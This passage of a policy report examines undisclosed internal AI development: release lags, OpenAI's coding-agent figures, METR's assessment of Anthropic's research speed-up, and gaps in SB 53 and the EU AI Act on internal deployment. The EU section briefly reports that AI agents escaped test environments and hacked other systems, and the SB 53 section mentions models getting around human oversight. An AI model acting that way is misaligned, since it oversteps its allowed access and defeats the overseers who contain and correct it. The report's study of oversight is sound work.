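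The table also has a bias that makes the lag look too long, because it consists of famous cases, some of which became famous because the wait was long. It omits more ordinary models that Anthropic and OpenAI used internally before releasing them, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. If their lags were only a few weeks, adding them would lower the median considerably. The table is therefore good evidence that lags of several months occur, but weak evidence of how common they are.

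### The argument for a hidden frontier

Acharya and Delaney argued in August 2025 that AI systems considerably more capable than anything the public can use are increasingly hidden inside companies. They first note that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months in internal testing before release. This alone proves little, because any company has its newest model before anyone else can use it. The argument depends on whether the gap between internal and public models is large or growing.

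Undisclosed AI development is expected to grow as a result of what models can now do. When a model can do the work of software engineers and researchers, its developer may gain more by using it than by selling it to competitors. The developer can also use the model to build a more capable successor, which it has even more reason to keep private. If this continues, some of the most important models may never be released, and those would be the hardest for governments to monitor.

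Acharya and Delaney cite Google as one example. It was using AI to write over a quarter of its new code and encouraged its engineers to use an internal assistant trained on the company's own data. This shows that companies build AI tools that outsiders can't use, but it is weak evidence that those tools are more capable than public ones, because an assistant that knows Google's code is naturally most useful to people who work on it.

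The olympiad model is a better example, and the cases of 2026 strengthen the argument. The unit distance model and the models behind the cryptographic findings produced important results while unavailable to the public. The companies' stated reasons for withholding models differed from those that Acharya and Delaney emphasised. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did badly in safety tests. Neither said it was keeping a model to speed up its own research, though a company might prefer not to mention that motive.

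Acharya and Delaney also proposed that companies use the delay as an "adaptation buffer" by giving new models to defenders first, so that they could find and fix software flaws before attackers had the same tools. Anthropic later did much the same with Mythos Preview, as did OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra. Some of the delay in these two cases was therefore a deliberate safety measure that the companies had announced.

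### Pressure to release

The main counter-argument is that competition keeps companies from holding back their best models. Buck argues that OpenAI was able to keep GPT-4 unreleased for seven months because it was far ahead of its competitors, and that it probably could not do so now. Companies tend to release models soon after training and testing them, so employees learn about new capabilities only slightly earlier than everyone else.

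To quantify the advantage of being an insider, Buck asked how far into the future an outsider would have to see to learn as much that is useful for AI safety as an employee of a leading company does. The answer was 2.5 months, close to the median answer from employees Buck had asked. This is an informal guess for a well-connected researcher who hears rumours and talks to people at the companies. The figure would be higher for someone who relies on published information.

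The estimate can be shorter than most of the lags in the table because news about a model can get out before its release. People heard about Q* ten months before they could use o1. Employees also have a limited view, since someone at OpenAI learns little about Anthropic's unreleased models, and large companies keep some projects secret even from their own staff. Insiders can misjudge even the projects they know about. Buck notes that ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who built it.

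Another part of the counter-argument is that companies may not have many important technical secrets. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best closed ones, although their developers have less computing power and worse data. But Buck acknowledges that developers of open-weight models probably train them partly on the outputs of closed models, so the models can be close in ability even if the developers know much less about building one from scratch.

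The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Buck expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term but thinks it could grow a great deal if AI sped up one company's research so much that the company no longer feared its competitors. Acharya and Delaney expect a similar feedback loop. The main question is whether any company will get far enough ahead to stop worrying about sales and market share.

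By December 2026 there was no clear sign of this. Anthropic and OpenAI made their cryptographic discoveries separately and apparently around the same time, which suggests that neither was far ahead in that field. They are also adding safeguards to stop both their commercial and internal models from helping to develop cryptographic attacks. They would have less reason to add them to the commercial models if they thought only their unreleased models could be dangerous.

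### What researchers expected

Researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 were divided on whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research. Of the 20 with a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. Some expected laboratories inside large technology companies to have more freedom to hold models back, because they depend less on selling access. Three doubted that a company could keep its advantage for long, since employees change jobs, spies steal secrets, and competitors make the same discoveries.

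Field and colleagues found seven of their 25 participants through publications on subjects such as self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample was not random. They used Claude to sort the answers into categories and did not measure how closely a second person's coding of the interviews would have matched their own.

Events have not clearly favoured either group. In 2026 the leading companies restricted some models, shelved one and released others in stages. Two participants said they would see it as a milestone towards automated AI research if companies kept models internal for a competitive advantage. Outsiders would find that milestone hard to recognise, because a company may also hold a model back for safety reasons or because it is not ready.

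### Rankings and forecasts based on public models

Most rankings compare only models that outsiders can test, so they partly measure how quickly each company releases its work. If two companies are equally advanced and one releases its models three months sooner, that company will usually look stronger. According to Semafor, OpenAI said when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. OpenAI probably could not have tested it against models that Anthropic was keeping secret.

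The same problem affects comparisons between open and closed models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been an average of four months and eight points behind the best closed ones on its index of capabilities. If closed developers also had internal models three months ahead of their public ones, the best open-weight models would be about seven months behind the best closed models in existence, or 14 points at the same rate of two points a month. Developers of open-weight models may also have unreleased models, so the gap between what the two groups have built could be smaller.

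The olympiad result shows how forecasts can go wrong. Prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 at under 20 per cent, according to The Decoder. It also reported that the public models of the time did not reach even a bronze medal on the same problems, so this pessimism was reasonable. Forecasters, including the mathematician Terence Tao, seem to have assumed that a model would need special training on olympiad proofs, with experts grading every step. But OpenAI had found a more general method that outsiders did not know about.

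One surprise does not prove that the markets were badly calibrated, because events with a 20 per cent chance should happen one time in five. The markets' criteria for a gold medal were also slightly stricter than OpenAI's. But people inside OpenAI had information that would have changed the odds.

The effect of hidden models on a longer forecast depends on whether the lag is changing:

public capability now = internal capability one lag ago

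If the lag is always six months, a graph of public models will show the right rate of progress, but six months late. If forecasters use that graph to predict when AI will first be able to do something, their predictions will also be about six months late, unless they mean the first public model that can do it.

A changing lag distorts the apparent rate of progress too. If the lag falls from ten months to three over two years, public models advance by 31 months' worth of internal progress in 24 months, and progress looks 29 per cent faster than it is. If the lag rises from three months to ten over the same period, public models advance by only 17 months' worth, and progress looks 29 per cent slower than it is. A slowdown in public models could therefore mean that research has slowed or that companies are waiting longer to release their work. Forecasters could tell which if companies published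 the date their staff first used each model.

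## What insiders, evaluators and disclosure laws bring out

Accounts, chips and announcements give only indirect evidence of hidden research. Employees and the few outsiders a company lets in can see the research itself. How much the public learns from them depends on who controls the information. Companies choose what they publish and usually set conditions for outside evaluators. Officials can demand documents but often have to keep them confidential.

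### What OpenAI published about its own research

In 2026 OpenAI published two reports with the main title *Research acceleration*, both on how its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. The September report put the median researcher's use at more than $600 a day by mid-August. The report of 18 November has newer figures. The median for October was $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Both amounts are at list prices, which are what an outside customer would pay for the same use.

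The figures cover the inference a company runs for its own researchers, a cost that estimates based on training runs leave out. At $2,400 a day per researcher, it comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers (an invented figure), the total would be $1.2 billion a year, or about 2 per cent of the $50 billion that Epoch AI thinks the company has committed to computing in 2026. The research expense in a company's accounts should already include this cost, so adding it would count it twice.

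Multiplying the median by the number of staff underestimates the total, because some people use far more than others. In August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used more than $7,000 a day. If they had used only $7,000, the next 40 per cent only $600 and everyone else nothing, the average would still have been $940. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. List prices, however, probably overstate what OpenAI pays to run the models.

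The amounts also go out of date quickly. Median use roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October, which fits Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But the work agents do may not have grown as fast. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday in August and 5.7 in October, which is less than double. Researchers may have switched to more expensive models or had agents do more per hour, or the typical researcher may have been catching up with the heaviest users.

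OpenAI also estimated how often agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share completed without human help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The results ranged by type of work from 25 per cent for writing code that serves models to 79 per cent for checking training runs. As The Rundown AI notes, researchers were delegating different tasks by October, so some of the improvement may have come from better choices about what to delegate.

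The September report reveals much more about how researchers work than about how large the research is. Its text does not give the number of researchers or chips, or list the projects. OpenAI said it would balance transparency against protecting security and proprietary information.

Outsiders can sometimes work out more than a company states. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Within a week, the chips allocated to Astra in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. The chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline. If Astra had been using 100 units of computing power, it lost 59.2 units and other models gained about 50. Since those 50 units were a 17.2 per cent increase, the other models had been using about 293 units, so Astra had about a quarter of the total before the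 restriction. The report does not state that share, and its text does not show how many chips a unit represents.

Companies may publish such figures partly to support a policy they favour. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at the same time. The figures could still be accurate, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation might have chosen different ones.

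### An outside evaluator at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has had some of the deepest access of any outsider. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

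METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Its main calculation gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including more unreleased internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

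Readers cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

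METR also compared a public Anthropic report with its private version. In the public version, from August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was therefore close to Anthropic's best estimate but omitted the company's uncertainty.

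The omission mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

An evaluator can also identify weak evidence in a company's argument. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. A survey in OpenAI's November report has a similar weakness. It asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent. This shows that staff value the tools highly, but not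 how much faster they work with them.

### What California and the European Union require

California and the European Union (EU) require developers to report on some of their most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, explicitly covers internal use. Whether the EU's AI Act covers it is disputed.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
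| Training compute that triggers the main duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue test | More than $500 million in the previous year, for the duties on internal use | None |
| Who receives the reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What they learn about internal use | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months | Disputed |
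| What the public sees | The company's general safety framework, and reports on released models | A list of models that pose "systemic risk" |

SB 53 places its fullest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that meet both the computing and the revenue tests. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Their quarterly summaries to the state are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so California officials may know about an unreleased model that the public has never heard of. But the law covers risk, and does not require companies to report how much they spend on research or how many projects they have.

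Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies several gaps in these laws. SB 53 requires a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" internally, but does not define "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the length of time or how much the company relies on the results. A company that gradually expands a trial may never reach an obvious point at which it must do the review.

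Companies can also change internal models faster than they report on them. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a model in January, then adjusts it daily in February while connecting it to more internal tools. By March the model may be much more capable, though each change was small enough for the company to treat as immaterial. The next quarterly summary should cover the model, but officials receive only the summary, not the test results behind it. Neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act gives them a way to verify it.

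Officials must also know which companies to ask. The RAISE Act requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, while SB 53 has no register. Even a register of companies would not list their internal models.

### Whether the EU law covers internal models

Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act probably covers most internal use. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use". Its rules for general-purpose models, however, refer to placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper connect the two through recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

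The same recital also supports a narrower reading. It exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that a model that helps its researchers write code meets this test, though an opponent could reply that the research is essential to the company's next product.

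*Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary by Matteo Pistillo, leaves open whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal use. It examines several ways the Act might apply, including through the use of a system's output in the EU. This could matter for a company that runs a model only in California but sells the resulting software in Paris. The commentary then considers two objections based on exemptions for research.

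Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. This exemption is hard to apply when staff use a model that is still being trained. Anthropic, for example, gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation" during late-stage training. This was still testing on a broad reading of the exemption, but on a narrow one the exemption ended as soon as staff began to rely on the model for real work.

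Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company developed and put into service specifically for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper argue that this should not cover a model that helps to develop commercial products. They rely on an earlier version of Pistillo's work here, so the two papers are not independent support for this point. A company would also find it difficult to claim the exemption for a general-purpose model such as the one that solved the unit distance problem, since OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics.

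Pistillo argues that these provisions can complement each other, with the general rule covering internal use and the exemptions excluding limited parts of it. If so, the Act would cover much internal deployment. Even then, under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers prepare detailed model reports only when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays internal, Kwon and Casper expect officials to receive mainly a high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

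The European Commission may soon have to take a position. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) said that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the research exemption excluded such testing from the law. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could begin that month.

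### What the thresholds would catch

SB 53's rules on frontier models have a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which excludes many important models. Anthropic has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than this, so the rules would not apply to them, even though some set new records. Anthropic would still have to report on any larger model it had, but it could use a very capable smaller model throughout the company without mentioning it in the quarterly summaries.

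The threshold also applies to each model separately, although a model's total includes later stages such as reinforcement learning. A company could train 20 models with 5 × 10²⁵ operations each, or 10²⁷ in total, without reaching it. Since most research compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs, a company could do a great deal of research below the threshold.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers many more models. Under the chip-rental assumptions used earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $9 million, compared with $94 million for 10²⁶. Many startups could afford the smaller run and a few could afford the larger one, but SB 53's revenue test would exempt nearly all of them from reporting on internal use.

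| Unreleased general-purpose model | Quarterly summaries under SB 53 | Main duties under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer, 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Yes | If the Act covers internal use |
| Large developer, 5 × 10²⁵ operations | No | If the Act covers internal use |
| Startup without revenue, 2 × 10²⁶ operations | No | If the Act covers internal use and the startup has a link to the EU |
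| Startup without revenue, 10²⁴ operations | No | No |

Because money from investors is not revenue, a stealth startup could raise several billion dollars, train a model as large as any in the world and still not count as a large frontier developer until the year after its sales passed $500 million. It would have some duties under SB 53, such as reporting critical safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers, but officials would learn about the company through these only if something went wrong or somebody complained.

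The EU law has no such exemption for companies without revenue. It requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. This could reveal a startup before it launches, but a startup that has not yet placed a model on the market or put one into service can argue that it is not a provider, and one with no connection to the EU is outside the law.

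Another reason many of the new AI startups would escape both laws is that they are building specialised models. Accelerated Understanding's physics model, for example, probably does not count as general-purpose.

### Proposals for wider disclosure

Most proposals for wider disclosure would have companies report how they use their models, their computing power, or both. Anthropic has proposed measuring how it divides its computing power, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee the agents. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The measure depends partly on Claude's own ratings, and The Rundown AI warns that it is not comparable with OpenAI's task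 success rate.

Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would also check safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI goes further in one respect by arguing that the law should require companies to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors.

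In a comment on the US government's AI action plan, METR suggested that the government prepare to require reports of training runs above a certain size. This may be the most useful proposal for measuring undisclosed research, and one of the simplest. Officials would learn about large models that companies never release, but they would still miss the smaller experiments that take up most of the research budget.

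Kwon and Casper consider two ways to decide when the duties should begin. The first is based on how a company uses a model, for example whether it relies on the model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This would target the right models, but officials would depend on the company's description of that use. The second is a threshold for the total computing power a company uses to run a model. This would be easier to verify and would catch heavy use of a model that took little computing power to train, but it might also catch harmless uses.

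A disclosure rule's coverage also depends on how it defines internal deployment. Kwon and Casper use a narrow definition that excludes models already on sale, which is why Charnock and colleagues reject it. If a reporting rule used that definition, OpenAI's figures on coding agents would leave out any use of its public models. SB 53 avoids this problem by referring to a developer's internal use of its frontier models, whether or not they are also available to customers.

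### The case against wider disclosure

The main objection to disclosure is that it would help competitors. A company's training methods and test results can take years of expensive work to develop. Confidential reports reduce this risk but do not remove it, because officials may leak them, hackers may steal them, or public records laws may force their release. METR's experience suggests that companies take the risk seriously, since Anthropic let outsiders see the evidence but would not let them publish most of it.

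Companies do not always agree on which information is too valuable to share. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan observed that companies rarely share such data, then published Anthropic's equivalent. Both companies may have been willing to publish their losses because the losses did not reveal the methods used to achieve them.

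In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, written for METR, Chan (2025) accepts that transparency can conflict with security. Chan wants companies to publish their policies for deciding when to build larger models, for disclosing dangerous capabilities and for reducing risks from internal use, but does not ask them to share everything about their models. Such policies would be safer to publish than details of an unreleased model, but they would reveal little about how much research a company does.

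Disclosure also takes time and skilled people. The METR assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's work. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take about 550 weeks of work a year, or around a dozen full-time staff. The companies could easily afford that, but few people have the expertise and independence to do the work. Kwon and Casper add that rules that cover too many experiments could discourage legitimate research.

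These objections are much stronger against publishing methods than against publishing totals. A competitor would learn little about how to train a better model from a company's annual spending on experiments. Kwon and Casper also note that banks, nuclear operators and drug companies already give regulators confidential information, though setting this up took substantial administrative work.

### Employees who speak out

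Kwon and Casper point out that employees may be the only reliable source when a company breaks rules on internal use. Leaks have revealed OpenAI's accounts, its Q* project and Meta's plans for new models. But people tend to leak what seems dramatic or wrong, and they usually know only part of a company, so a leak can show that one project exists but not how many others there are.

SB 53 protects employees who report dangers if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This could leave out an engineer who only helps to train a model. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules on frontier AI. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the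 company, but does not mention journalists or outside evaluators. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protections.

The limits of such protections began to matter more on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

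Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

It is unclear from the published statements who is right. There can be good reasons both for a company to control sensitive information and for a researcher who works with an evaluator to share some of it. SB 53 might not protect such conversations, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators, which would make outside assessments less informative.

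### Subpoenas

The US government can also use existing powers to demand information. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models.

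The FTC can subpoena documents that a company would never publish, but it is investigating whether companies treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, not how much research they do. It may therefore find information about internal projects only where they are involved in an incident or a misleading statement. It also generally has to keep such documents confidential unless it brings a case. Court cases can reveal a lot, as the prosecution of a former Apple engineer did about Apple's car project, but usually years after the work began.

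Congress has more freedom to publish what it obtains. After METR's assessment came out, the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agreed and argued that legislators should see the full METR report, including the parts Anthropic removed.
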